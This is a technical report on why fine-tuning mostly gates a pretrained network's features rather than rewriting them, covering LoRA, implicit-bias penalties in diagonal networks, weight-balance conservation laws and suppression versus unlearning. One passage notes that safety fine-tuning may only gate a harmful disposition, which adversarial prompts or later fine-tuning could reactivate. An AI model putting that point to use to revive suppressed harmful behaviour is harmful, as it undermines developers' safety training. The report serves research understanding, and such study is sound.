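# Why fine-tuning tends to gate a pretrained network's features rather than rewrite them

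## What it means to gate or rewrite a feature

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned from a much larger and more general body of data. A comparatively short second round of training can turn a language model that continues almost any text into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. Although the behaviour can change dramatically, researchers often find most of what the first round built still in place inside the network. A common explanation is that fine-tuning mainly gates the network's features (changes how strongly or on which inputs they affect the output) and less often rewrites them (changes what they detect).

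### Training and fine-tuning

A network computes its output through many layers of simple arithmetic, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each weight by a small step in the direction that would lower the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Pretraining is the first and largest round of training. For a language model, it usually means predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text.

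Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights instead of random ones. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a target answer, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token. Preference-based fine-tuning uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the original model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the score comes from a second model fitted to human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Fine-tuning steps tend to be small. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes the learning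 rate as often one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the form of the change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and add a product of two thin matrices, so that a layer computes

W₀x + BAx

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and r is far smaller than the dimensions of W₀. B starts at zero, which means the network starts out unchanged. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, a rank r of one or two could suffice where the full rank was 12,288. Low rank does not by itself mean gating, however. A rank-one update can turn down a single unit's output, and it can also turn the incoming weights of every unit in a layer towards a new direction.

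### One hidden unit

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. The smallest useful example is one hidden unit:

output = v · ReLU(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of input numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w · x is the sum of the inputs weighted by w. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The upstream weights w and b compute the feature, and the readout weight v carries it to the output.

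Suppose a ReLU unit has input weights w = (3, 4), bias b = −5 and output weight v = 2. For the input x = (2, 1), w · x = 10, so the unit's activation is 5 and its output is 10. Halving v halves the output on every input. Lowering b to −15 raises the threshold, so the unit outputs zero on (2, 1) but still responds to a stronger example of the same pattern, such as (3, 3). Both changes gate the feature. Rotating w by a right angle to (4, −3), with the original v and b, rewrites the feature because the unit now detects a different pattern. It outputs zero on both (2, 1) and (3, 3) but responds to (3, 0). The raised threshold and the rotated weights both give zero on (2, 1), so behaviour on a handful of prompts cannot show whether fine-tuning gated or rewrote a feature.

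A change of variables makes the distinction exact. ReLU lets positive factors pass straight through, so multiplying w and b by ten and dividing v by ten leaves the unit's output untouched. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, use this property to describe each unit by a magnitude, m = v‖w‖, and a direction, θ = w/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Their units have no bias term. Adding one gives

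output = m · ReLU(θ · x − τ), with τ = −b/‖w‖

In the example, m is 10, θ is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 1. Changing m or τ gates the feature, while changing θ rewrites it. Lengthening w without changing its direction counts as gating, even though it alters upstream weights.

Whether to treat the threshold as part of a unit's direction is partly a convention. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes b in the direction, so a threshold shift is a rotation in its analysis. That makes sense for the networks it studies, which take a single number as input, because w can then point only up or down the number line and a unit mostly has to learn its threshold. With thousands of input dimensions, it is more natural to treat the threshold separately, although a large enough shift can leave a unit responding to so few inputs that it is questionable to call it the same feature.

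Their equations also show why a gated feature can last. Only training examples on which a unit is active can change the unit's direction. If it is inactive on all of them, its direction stays fixed, even under weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights), which reduces only its magnitude. So once fine-tuning has made a unit inactive on all of the fine-tuning data, it can no longer rewrite that unit.

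DoRA, a variant of LoRA, applies a similar split to whole weight matrices by training their magnitude and direction separately. The survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) summarises the observation that motivated it. In full fine-tuning, larger changes in direction go with smaller changes in magnitude, while in ordinary LoRA the two grow together. The balance between the two kinds of change therefore depends on the training method as well as the task. However, these are directions of weights, which need not align with individual features.

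### Why the line blurs in a transformer

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain blocks built from the same kind of unit. Lee, Bai and colleagues write such a block as a sum over units in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Each unit has a key vector (its upstream weights), which determines how strongly it fires, and a value vector (its readout weights), which it adds to a running state that later layers use. Many transformers use a smoother curve than ReLU, so the split into magnitude and direction holds only approximately.

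A bigger difficulty is that a layer can represent more features than it has units, which is known as superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues from the pigeonhole principle that single units must then respond to several features. Turning down one such unit weakens several features a little, so gating one feature cleanly may require changes to many units, some of them rotations.

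Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, therefore work with features directly. They treat a layer's activation as a sum of feature vectors φᵢ, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present in the input, and they describe training as scaling and rotating those vectors. Rotating φᵢ changes the direction in which the layer writes the feature, but the feature may still detect exactly what it did before, unlike in the one-unit example, where rotating w changes what the unit detects.

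Depth adds a further complication, because a change in one layer can be a gate for the next. Suppose a later unit reads an activation h, and fine-tuning an earlier layer adds the same vector δ to h on every input. The unit now computes

w · (h + δ) + b = w · h + (b + w · δ)

which is a change of threshold, although none of the unit's own weights has moved. Lee and colleagues found an effect of this sort after using DPO to reduce toxic text: small shifts across the layers kept nearly unchanged toxic units from firing. If the earlier change varies with the input, the later unit can end up detecting a different property of the original text, again with its own weights intact. Whether a change gates or rewrites therefore depends on which layer one looks at and which input one measures from.

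### Moved, survived, recoverable

Reports that fine-tuning "barely changes" a network conflate three claims: the weights moved little, the features survived, and further training or a new readout can recover those features.

The size of a weight change does not determine whether a feature survives. The tenfold rescaling above changes the weights greatly but has no other effect, whereas a tiny change can silence a unit that barely clears its threshold. *Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) measures size and preservation separately. Relative weight change divides the size of the update by the size of the original matrix. The stability index compares the 32 strongest singular directions of each matrix (the directions along which it acts most powerfully) before and after training, with 1 for complete overlap. Random updates leave those directions far more intact than fine-tuning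 updates of the same size, so the size of a small weight change is little guide to preservation unless its direction is also known. The index measures weights rather than features. It correlated closely (0.92) with the similarity of activations, but across only five encoders for satellite images.

A surviving feature may still be hard to read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates linear representation from linear accessibility: a feature can contribute a direction to the activations without any linear readout recovering it accurately. Masip and colleagues quantify the crowding with a feature's allocated capacity,

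Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

which is 1 when no other feature overlaps with it. For two features of equal length at 60 degrees, it falls to 0.8. If φᵢ turns while keeping its capacity, later layers misread it, and realigning the readout repairs the damage. Lost capacity is worse, because no later layer can restore it. Similarity scores can miss the misreading altogether. The experiments in *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) rotate activations in a way that preserves every distance between them, and the network's behaviour can still change, since the remaining layers expect the old orientation.

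Recovery has to be tested separately, usually with a relearning test, which involves training the network briefly and measuring how quickly the lost behaviour returns. A quick return suggests suppression, meaning that the network still computes the feature or could easily do so again. But a network might relearn quickly either because it kept the feature or because it kept related ones from which the feature is easy to rebuild. Only a comparison with a control network that never had the feature can distinguish these explanations.

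### The thesis and what would count against it

Jain and colleagues ask whether fine-tuning creates new capabilities or modulates existing ones. They list three ways training might deal with an unwanted capability: add a minimal transformation on top of it, delete it, or amplify a competing capability. Deletion is a form of rewriting, but the other two can work by gating alone. This report examines the claim that when pretraining has already supplied features relevant to the new task, ordinary fine-tuning changes behaviour mostly by gating those features and rewrites few of them.

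Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, defend a strong version of this view. They split what LoRA adds at each matrix into a constant vector and an input-dependent remainder. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, the constant part alone kept 85% of LoRA's gain. They then trained only a single constant vector per layer and reached a mean accuracy of 0.746, against 0.745 for rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 for the original models. By the algebra above, a constant shift acts on the next layer's units much as a change of threshold would, and every weight was frozen, so this is about as close to pure gating as an experiment on real language models can come.

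This result shows that gating is enough for these tasks, but not that LoRA only gates. LoRA still kept 61% of its gain without the constant part, and kept more when the constant part was removed in two other ways. The constant part did least well, at 74%, on letter ciphers and lookup tables, whose arbitrary rules the model could learn only from the fine-tuning data.

The thesis would be weakened if fine-tuning succeeded by reorganising pretrained directions where gating alone failed, or if an old feature took as long to relearn as it first took to learn. Turkoglu and colleagues report a case of the first kind. In models pretrained on natural images, the stability index stayed near 0.99 after fine-tuning and the weights changed by about 5%. In models for satellite data, the index averaged about 0.54. They also tried singular-value fine-tuning, which can only strengthen or weaken a matrix's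 existing directions. It mostly matched or beat full fine-tuning on natural images, but fell 18 points behind on TimeMatch, a crop-classification benchmark. Most of these runs used one fixed training configuration, so we can be more confident that there is a gap than about how large it is.

Fine-tuning can also build new features, as Boursier and Flammarion (2026) prove in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. They study a task that needs one more feature than pretraining supplied. If the readout weights adapt much faster than the upstream ones, and the spare unit starts out very small, the network learns the missing feature while the old ones stay in place. Training all layers at the same rate can substantially modify the old features. The result is compatible with the claim that fine-tuning tends to gate features rather than rewrite them,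 because this task cannot be solved without the missing feature.

The difference matters in safety training, where developers fine-tune a model to stop doing something harmful. If training has only gated the harmful disposition, an adversarial prompt or later fine-tuning may reactivate it, whereas a disposition that training has removed would have to be taught again. Jain and colleagues warn that a developer could reactivate a gated disposition by accident while training on an unrelated task.

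Theorists offer five accounts of why gating should be the usual outcome, and more than one can be true of the same network. In the implicit-bias account, among the solutions that fit the new data, gradient descent favours those that reuse existing features. In the suppression account, silencing a feature takes a smaller change than dismantling the computation that produces it. The intrinsic-dimension account is based on the finding that fine-tuning can succeed by changing the weights along very few directions. In the near-linear account, a pretrained network changes so little during fine-tuning that it behaves like a linear model built on fixed features. In the loss-basin account, fine-tuning stays inside the connected region of low loss that pretraining had already reached.

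## How gradient descent prices old features against new ones

A large network can usually fit a small set of fine-tuning examples in many ways, some of which reuse pretrained features while others build new ones. The solution it reaches depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent, which is its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In a few simple models, theorists can write this bias as a formula and compare the penalties for using old and new features.

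### The nearest solution

In linear regression the prediction is w · x, and the interesting case has more weights than training examples. Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, analyse gradient descent that takes one example at a time. With learning rate η and target y, each step is

w ← w + η (y − w · x) x

Every step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so the total change is a combination of training inputs. Any two weight vectors that fit the data give the same w · x on each training input, so their difference is at right angles to every training input. By Pythagoras' theorem, gradient descent therefore reaches the solution closest to the starting weights. The proof requires a small enough learning rate and some w that fits the data exactly. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) gives the same argument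 for weights that start at zero, where the closest solution is also the shortest.

Suppose pretraining leaves a linear model's weights at (1, 0), and fine-tuning has a single example, x = (1, 1) with target 3. Any two weights that sum to 3 fit it. Gradient descent moves along (1, 1) and stops at (2, 1), a distance of 1.41, whereas (3, 0) and (1, 2) are each 2 away. The example does not constrain the difference between the two weights, so it stays at its pretrained value of 1. From (0, 0), gradient descent would have reached (1.5, 1.5).

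If this result carried over to deep networks, it would go a long way towards explaining why fine-tuning preserves so much. It doesn't carry over exactly, because in a deep network the distance that the weights travel is a poor measure of how much the function changes. Suppose a feature reaches the output through an upstream weight u and a readout weight v, so that its coefficient is β = uv. If both weights are 1, raising each by 0.1 raises β by 0.21. If both are 0.01, the same two changes raise β by only 0.012. The gradient on u is v times the gradient on β, and the gradient on v is u times it, so with very small steps

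dβ/dt = −(u² + v²) g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to β. In linear regression, the factor in front of g is the same for every feature. Here it is larger for features whose weights are already large, so their coefficients move faster.

As a result, gradient descent no longer ends at the nearest coefficients. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) shows that for a family of such parametrisations, gradient descent minimises a convex function other than distance. The form of that function depends on how the weights combine into coefficients.

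### The price of a feature

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found this function for diagonal linear networks, which are about the simplest networks with two layers. Each input number is a feature and reaches the output through its own pair of weights. The network also has a second copy of each pair and subtracts that copy's output, which allows negative coefficients and lets the network start with an output of zero.

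Such a network can compute only weighted sums of its inputs, like linear regression, but the solution gradient descent reaches depends on the size of the starting weights. When they are large, gradient descent minimises the sum of the squared coefficients, which spreads the prediction over many features. When they are very small, it minimises the sum of the absolute values, which tends to leave most coefficients at zero. If only r of d inputs matter, a network with small starting weights can find them from roughly r log d examples, while one with large starting weights needs a number proportional to d. This sparse solution is hard to reach in practice because the starting weights may have to be exponentially small.

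Lippl and Lindsey apply this theory to fine-tuning. They pretrain a diagonal network from almost zero weights, which leaves a feature with pretrained coefficient β₀ an upstream weight of size √|β₀|. They then reset every readout weight to a small value γ, copy the upstream weights into both pathways so that the output starts at zero, and fine-tune until the network fits the new data. Among all the coefficients that fit, gradient descent reaches the set with the lowest total penalty, to which each feature contributes

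s · q(2β/s)

where s = |β₀| + γ² and q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2).

The factor u² + v² determines how fast a coefficient moves, and s is its value at the start of fine-tuning. G is the negative gradient on a coefficient, summed over all of fine-tuning. Solving the equations of motion for the four weights gives β = s · sinh(2G), so a coefficient reaches β when G = ½ arcsinh(β/s). The slope of the penalty at β is 2 arcsinh(β/s), which is four times that G, so the penalty is steeper for features that take more accumulated gradient to move.

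Gradient descent minimises such a quantity because of the form its gradients take. The gradient on each coefficient is a weighted sum of that feature's values in the training examples, with the same weights for every feature, and G has the same form. A solution that minimises a penalty while fitting the data must satisfy the same condition, with the slope of the penalty in place of G. Woodworth and colleagues use this match to derive the penalty from the dynamics.

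The formula has two useful limits. For a strong pretrained feature, 2β/s is small and q(z) is close to z²/4, so the penalty is about β²/s, or β²/|β₀| when γ is negligible. For an absent feature, s shrinks to γ² and 2β/s is huge. There q(z) is close to z(ln z − 1), which makes the penalty about

2|β| (ln(2|β|/γ²) − 1)

or |β| times a logarithmic factor.

With β = 0.5 and γ² = 0.0001, the penalty for using a feature is about 0.25 if its pretrained coefficient was 1, and about 8.2, more than 30 times as much, if pretraining never used it. The old feature's coefficient could rise to about 3.4 before its penalty matched that of the new feature at 0.5. This advantage requires a small readout at the start. With γ² = 10, the two penalties would be 0.023 and 0.025, and gradient descent would treat old and new features almost alike.

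Gradient descent favours old features but still learns new ones when the data require them. Lippl and Lindsey generated a pretraining task and a fine-tuning task from 40 features each, with 20 or 30 shared between them. Fine-tuning both layers generalised better than training from scratch, so the old features helped. It also generalised better than training only the readout, so the network was learning the missing features too.

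### Few features or old ones

Gradient descent also tends to spread a task over many strong old features but to add only a few new ones. This is because splitting a coefficient of 0.5 between two identical old features halves the penalty, from 0.245 to 0.124, while splitting it between two identical new ones reduces the penalty by only about 8%.

Lippl and Lindsey describe the range between these limits with two elasticities. The ℓ-order is the percentage by which the penalty rises when β rises by 1%. A value of 1 means a bias towards few features, and a value of 2 means no such bias. Feature dependence is the percentage change in the penalty when the pretrained coefficient rises by 1%, so it is 0 if pretraining makes no difference and −1 if the penalty is inversely proportional to the old coefficient. With γ = 0, the two always add up to 1, because doubling both β and β₀ doubles the penalty.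 For β = 0.5 the formula gives:

| Pretrained coefficient | Penalty | ℓ-order | Feature dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 1.55 | −0.55 |
| 0.01 | 3.63 | 1.27 | −0.27 |
| 0.001 | 5.91 | 1.17 | −0.17 |

Gradient descent can combine a moderate bias toward old features with a moderate bias toward using few features, although no row has both biases at their strongest. It then favours a small subset of the features learned in pretraining, which Lippl and Lindsey call nested feature selection. This is close to pure gating, since the network keeps some old features and leaves the rest unused.

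By default, their diagonal networks needed almost as many examples when the new task used a smaller subset of the 40 pretrained features. Scaling down all the weights between pretraining and fine-tuning changed this, as the formula predicts. Multiplying the weights by about 0.3 divides s by ten, which moves one row down the table. ReLU networks benefited from the nested structure without rescaling. The penalty for ReLU networks can explain that, but Lippl and Lindsey derived it after seeing the effect, so this doesn't count as a successful prediction.

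They looked for the same behaviour in image classifiers pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned to tell the other two apart. If a network selects a subset of its old features, its activations should vary along fewer dimensions after fine-tuning, and nearly all of those dimensions should come from pretraining. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, showed this pattern only after they scaled its weights down, which also improved its accuracy. A vision transformer showed it without rescaling, and scaling its weights up or down made it less accurate. The shallow theory cannot explain why the two architectures differ. These measurements describe whole layers, so they are only indirect evidence about individual features.

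### The price of turning a unit

In a diagonal network every feature is a fixed input, so fine-tuning can gate a feature but never rewrite it. To allow for rewriting, Lippl and Lindsey derive a second penalty for networks of ReLU units, equal to the total squared change in the weights. Suppose pretraining left a unit with upstream weights of length a, and the reset left it with readout weight γ. The new task needs the unit to have magnitude m and a direction whose cosine with the old direction is ρ. If the new upstream weights have length u, the readout weight must be m/u, and the squared change is

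(m/u − γ)² + u² + a² − 2uaρ

The last three terms are the law of cosines for the distance between the old and new upstream weights. The penalty is the minimum of the whole expression over u.

With a = 1, γ = 0 and m = 0.5, using the unit in its old direction takes a weight change of 0.21. Turning it by 26 degrees (ρ = 0.9) takes 0.44, and turning it by a right angle takes 2.0. Building the feature in a spare unit with weights near zero takes 1.0. Gating an old unit that already points the right way therefore takes the least change. A modest rotation still takes less than building a new unit, but beyond about 52 degrees, using a spare unit takes less than rewriting the old one.

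Using a spare unit becomes the better option if the new task needs only a weak version of the feature. At m = 0.05, the penalty is 0.10 for using a spare unit and 0.19 for turning the strong old unit by 26 degrees. Lippl and Lindsey's simulations are consistent with this. Pretraining on features with a cosine of 0.9 to the required ones helped when both sets had similar magnitudes, but when the new features were much weaker, pretraining helped only if the directions were identical.

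This penalty is less well founded than the one for diagonal networks, because Lippl and Lindsey did not prove that gradient descent minimises it in ReLU networks. They use the smallest weight change as a stand-in for the true implicit bias, which is much harder to derive. Also, a unit whose upstream and readout weights are exactly zero would receive no gradient, however small the penalty for recruiting it.

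### Where pretraining stores a feature's strength

So far s has depended only on the pretrained coefficient and the readout reset. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, show that it also depends on the weights from which pretraining itself began. They describe those weights by an absolute scale, c = u² + v², and a relative scale, λ = (u² − v²)/c, which is positive when the upstream weights are larger than the readout weights. After pretraining and the same reset as before,

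s = c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β₀/c)²)) + γ²

When c is tiny, this reduces to (1 + λ)|β₀| + γ². Lippl and Lindsey's version is the case λ = 0.

The relative scale matters because the reset erases the readout weights and keeps the upstream ones. If λ is close to −1, pretraining stores most of a feature's strength in the readout, and the reset removes it. With c = 0.001, γ = 0 and β = 0.5, the penalty on a new feature is about 21 times that on an old one of strength 1 when λ = 0, but only 2.7 times when λ = −0.99. The two networks could compute identical functions at the end of pretraining and still differ this much in how strongly they favour old features. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) found that, on single tasks, imbalance between the layers in either direction makes training lazier, meaning that the internal features stay nearly fixed. In fine-tuning, the direction matters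 because the reset erases only one of the two layers.

Anguita and colleagues distinguish four training regimes. "Rich" training, the opposite of "lazy" training, changes the features. In a diagonal network, this means selecting a few of them.

| Regime | How to reach it | What gradient descent minimises | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | λ near −1, small γ | Sum of \|β\| | Tasks that share no features with pretraining |
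| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Small c, λ near 1 | Sum of β²/\|β₀\| | Tasks that use the same features |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Large c or large γ | Sum of β² | None of the tasks compared |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Intermediate λ, small c and γ | A mixture of the above | Tasks that use a subset of the old features |

They also calculate how well a fine-tuned diagonal network generalises in each regime. The calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but its results closely matched simulations with 5,000 inputs. The case for reuse is weaker when pretraining had too little data to learn its own task accurately. A negative λ could then help even if both tasks used the same features, because fine-tuning could more easily correct what the network had learned badly.

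Anguita and colleagues tested the theory on a ResNet-18, again with 98 classes for pretraining and two for fine-tuning. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the earlier layers (their equivalent of a negative λ) improved accuracy after fine-tuning. A smaller overall scale also helped, as did a smaller readout at intermediate numbers of examples. Each change also moved the last layer towards the pattern expected of nested feature selection. The benefit of smaller early layers persisted with a different optimiser, a 60/40 split of the classes, and house-number images as the fine-tuning task. However, the exact ordering of the scales they tried was inconsistent, and those differences were not statistically significant.

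They also pretrained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, in which results wrap around at a fixed number called the modulus, and then fine-tuned it on nine moduli. Some had appeared in pretraining, some shared prime factors with those that had, and some had only new prime factors. Smaller starting weights in the embedding layer generally improved performance. The moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder, which fits the idea that the network reuses features tied to particular factors, although the experiment did not examine those features directly.

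### A race between old and new features

The penalty describes where fine-tuning ends, but the same equations also show that old features respond faster than new ones. At the start, the gradient moves each coefficient in proportion to s. With γ² = 0.0001, an old feature of strength 1 therefore responds about 10,000 times as fast as an absent one. If the old features can fit the new data, they do so before the new ones have grown, and with no error left, there is no gradient to build anything else. If they can't, the remaining error continues to drive growth in the new features, which accelerates as their weights increase.

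Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analyse a similar competition in deep linear networks with switches that turn parts of the network on or off for each input. In their main example, the network must map each of M kinds of input to each of M kinds of output, which makes M² tasks. It could give every task its own pathway or send them all through a shared one. If P tasks share a hidden pathway, its middle layer learns at a rate proportional to P/M², and its outer layers at a rate proportional to √P/M². With M = 10, a pathway shared by all 100 tasks learns 100 times as fast as a dedicated pathway in the middle layer, and 10 times as fast in the outer layers. The shared pathway removes most of the error first and comes to dominate the solution.

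The common pathway dominated reliably only once training covered about 40% of the input-output combinations. Above that level, the networks also handled combinations they had not been trained on, both in a toy task and in variants of two standard image datasets. The common pathway lost its advantage when the starting weights were large, because the initial random features were rich enough to fit each task separately.

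This may help explain why pretraining produces general-purpose features, which are more likely to be useful for a later task. Using it to explain fine-tuning is an extrapolation, because Saxe and colleagues train from small random weights and specify the switches in advance as part of the data. Their networks do not learn when to turn a feature on or off, as fine-tuning would have to.

### Reuse without suppression

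Both fine-tuning penalties depend on resetting the readout, which makes the network's output zero at the start of fine-tuning. A coefficient of zero then incurs no penalty, since q(0) = 0. Every old feature starts disconnected, and training only determines which ones are reconnected. This is a reasonable model of an image classifier that receives a new output layer for new classes. It fits language models less well, because they usually keep their output layer, so fine-tuning has to counteract features that already influence the text. In the reset models, dropping an old feature incurs no penalty by construction, so they cannot explain why gradient descent would suppress features rather than unlearn them.

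Anguita and colleagues reset the output partly to remove a complication. The sign of a pathway's contribution never changes during training, so without the reset the network would also favour features that keep their pretrained sign. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, study what happens when the network keeps its pretrained coefficients. They give each feature one pair of weights with β = uv and start the two layers almost equal, so that u² − v² = 2μ for a very small μ. Gradient descent then minimises a Bregman divergence from the pretrained coefficients, which is the height of a curve φ at β above the tangent to the curve at β₀. The curve is

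φ(β) = ½ [β · arcsinh(β/μ) − √(β² + μ²)]

As μ shrinks, φ comes to resemble a steep V with its point at zero. If β₀ is positive, the tangent at β₀ runs along the right arm of the V, so moving along that arm, even all the way down to zero, incurs no penalty to leading order. For a feature that pretraining did not use, the penalty is |β|, because the tangent at zero is flat. Reversing the sign of an old feature incurs a penalty of 2|β|, because the tangent keeps falling while the left arm rises.

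For a finite μ, even a change that keeps the sign has a small penalty. With μ = 0.0001 and a pretrained coefficient of 1, the penalty is 0.08 for halving the coefficient, 0.5 for removing it, and 5.0 for changing it to −0.5. Building a new feature with a coefficient of 0.5 has a penalty of 2.05 (the same as before, on a scale four times smaller). This is a better model of suppression because the penalty for removing a feature is low but not zero by construction.

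Although removing an old feature incurs little penalty, Declèves and colleagues point out that the leading penalty does not favor removing old features that are irrelevant to the new task. With noiseless data, enough examples force the irrelevant coefficients to zero. With noisy data and early stopping, their guarantee rules out new irrelevant features but allows inherited ones to stay. A model could therefore retain an unwanted pretrained feature simply because nothing in the fine-tuning data counted against it.

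Removal in this model also doesn't leave the feature's computation intact. Gradient descent preserves the difference u² − v², so in nearly balanced layers both weights must shrink together. By the time β reaches zero, the upstream weight has fallen from 1 to about 0.014, and recovering the feature takes as much training as learning it from scratch. This is closer to unlearning than to suppression. If the upstream weight were much larger than the readout weight, it would mostly survive. The feature may be easier to recover before β reaches zero. Declèves and colleagues note that a feature that has just dropped out can be arbitrarily close to becoming active again.

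The implicit-bias account therefore explains reuse much better than suppression. It gives a precise reason why gradient descent should use existing features before building new ones, and it identifies conditions that weaken this tendency, such as weak pretrained features, a large new readout or a pretraining run that stored its features' strength in the readout. But the exact results assume squared error, vanishingly small steps and a single hidden layer whose features cannot rotate. They also describe each feature by one coefficient, which becomes zero whether training zeroes the feature's readout or removes the computation that produces the feature.

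## Why suppressing a feature costs less than unlearning it

In the balanced networks at the end of the last section, removing a pretrained feature shrank both its upstream weight and its readout, so little of the computation remained. The suppression account predicts that fine-tuning will make a smaller change, silencing the feature but leaving the computation that produces it in place. Either outcome can occur in a network with only two weights.

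### A chain of two weights

Suppose an upstream weight w₁ feeds a readout weight w₂, so that the feature contributes f = w₁w₂ to the output. Pretraining has left f at 1, and the fine-tuning data require 0.1. When gradient descent takes vanishingly small steps (gradient flow), each weight moves in proportion to the other:

dw₁/dt = −g w₂ and dw₂/dt = −g w₁

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to f. Multiplying the first equation by 2w₁ and the second by 2w₂ gives the same right-hand side, −2g w₁w₂. The squares of the two weights therefore change by equal amounts, and w₁² − w₂² stays constant throughout training. As with β in the last section, f changes at a rate proportional to w₁² + w₂².

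The constant difference and the target f = 0.1 together determine where the weights end up.

| Start (w₁, w₂) | End (w₁, w₂) | Distance moved | w₁² + w₂² at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 3, 1/3 | 2.98, 0.03 | 0.30 | 8.89 |
| 1/3, 3 | 0.03, 2.98 | 0.30 | 8.89 |

In the balanced chain, both weights fall by about two thirds. In the unbalanced chain, which starts from w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1/3, training suppresses the feature by shrinking the readout weight w₂ and barely changes the upstream weight w₁. If later training pushes f back up, the unbalanced chain initially recovers about 44 times as fast as the balanced one. Under a constant push, it returns fully to f = 1 about 11 times as fast.

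Gradient descent therefore does not always suppress a feature, even when suppression would change the weights less. In the balanced chain, lowering the readout alone from 1 to 0.1 would have moved the weights by 0.90 instead of 0.97. Gradient descent lowers both weights equally because they start equal and so receive equal gradients.

In the third row, the upstream weight collapses instead and the readout survives, yet f can return just as quickly as in the second row. A fast return is therefore weak evidence about which layer kept the feature. The two-weight chain also leaves out most of what pretraining builds, because its upstream weight is a single number, with a size but no direction to learn.

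*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves a version in which the upstream weight is a vector w and the readout is a number a. The gradient on w contains a factor of a, and an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one, so the direction of w turns at a rate proportional to a/‖w‖. In the balanced chain, this ratio stays at 1 while f falls, so the direction remains as easy to rotate. If ‖w‖ starts at 3 and a at 1/3, the ratio drops from 0.11 to 0.011. A long upstream vector with a small readout therefore largely keeps its direction while training suppresses the feature.

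Different learning rates can have the same effect as different weight sizes. With rates η₁ and η₂ for the two layers, the constant quantity becomes η₂w₁² − η₁w₂². If both weights start at 1 but the readout learns nine times as fast, the first-layer weight ends at 0.94 and the readout weight at 0.11. Training the early layers slowly can therefore produce suppression even in a balanced network.

The conservation law also holds in networks with many more than two weights. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove that for every ReLU or linear unit in a fully connected network of any depth, gradient flow preserves the squared length of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, derive similar laws for attention layers. They also show that a skip connection,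 which adds a block's input to its output, leaves the block's laws unchanged.

This generality poses a difficulty for the suppression account. Du and colleagues point out that if a network starts with small weights, the differences between its layers start small and stay small, so the layers remain balanced. Such a network would begin fine-tuning in the state where upstream and readout weights shrink together. Suppression would then need another cause, such as the unequal scale between layers that Anguita and colleagues vary, or one of the mechanisms below.

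### Many weights behind one link

Gradient descent responds to the lengths of weight vectors, not to the number of weights in them. So the intuitive argument for suppression can fail, which is that cutting the single link that may carry a feature to the output is simpler than changing the many weights that compute it. If 100 upstream weights of 0.01 each read an input of 1 and feed a readout weight of 1, their combined contribution is 1. Reducing it to 0.1 through the readout alone would take a change of 0.9, whereas lowering each upstream weight by 0.009 changes the upstream weight vector by a length of only 0.09. Gradient flow leaves the readout almost unchanged, at 0.995, and shrinks the upstream weights about tenfold, to near 0.001.

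Depth also supports the argument. In a chain of ten weights that all start at 1, gradient flow brings the product down to 0.1 by lowering every weight to about 0.79. The total change, measured as Euclidean distance, is 0.65, compared with 0.90 for lowering a single weight to 0.1. Each layer is scaled down by only about a fifth, so it still computes much what it did before. A deep network can thus suppress a feature without any imbalance, through small changes across many layers.

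Silencing a ReLU unit that barely fires takes a much smaller change than erasing its weights. Suppose the unit's upstream weight vector w has length 10, its input x has length 1, and w · x + b is 0.5. The smallest joint change in w and b that silences the unit on that input has size 0.35 and turns w by less than 1.5 degrees, while erasing w would take a change of size 10. The advantage shrinks when the unit fires more strongly. If w · x + b were 9, silencing the unit would take a change of size 6.4.

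### Behind a closed gate

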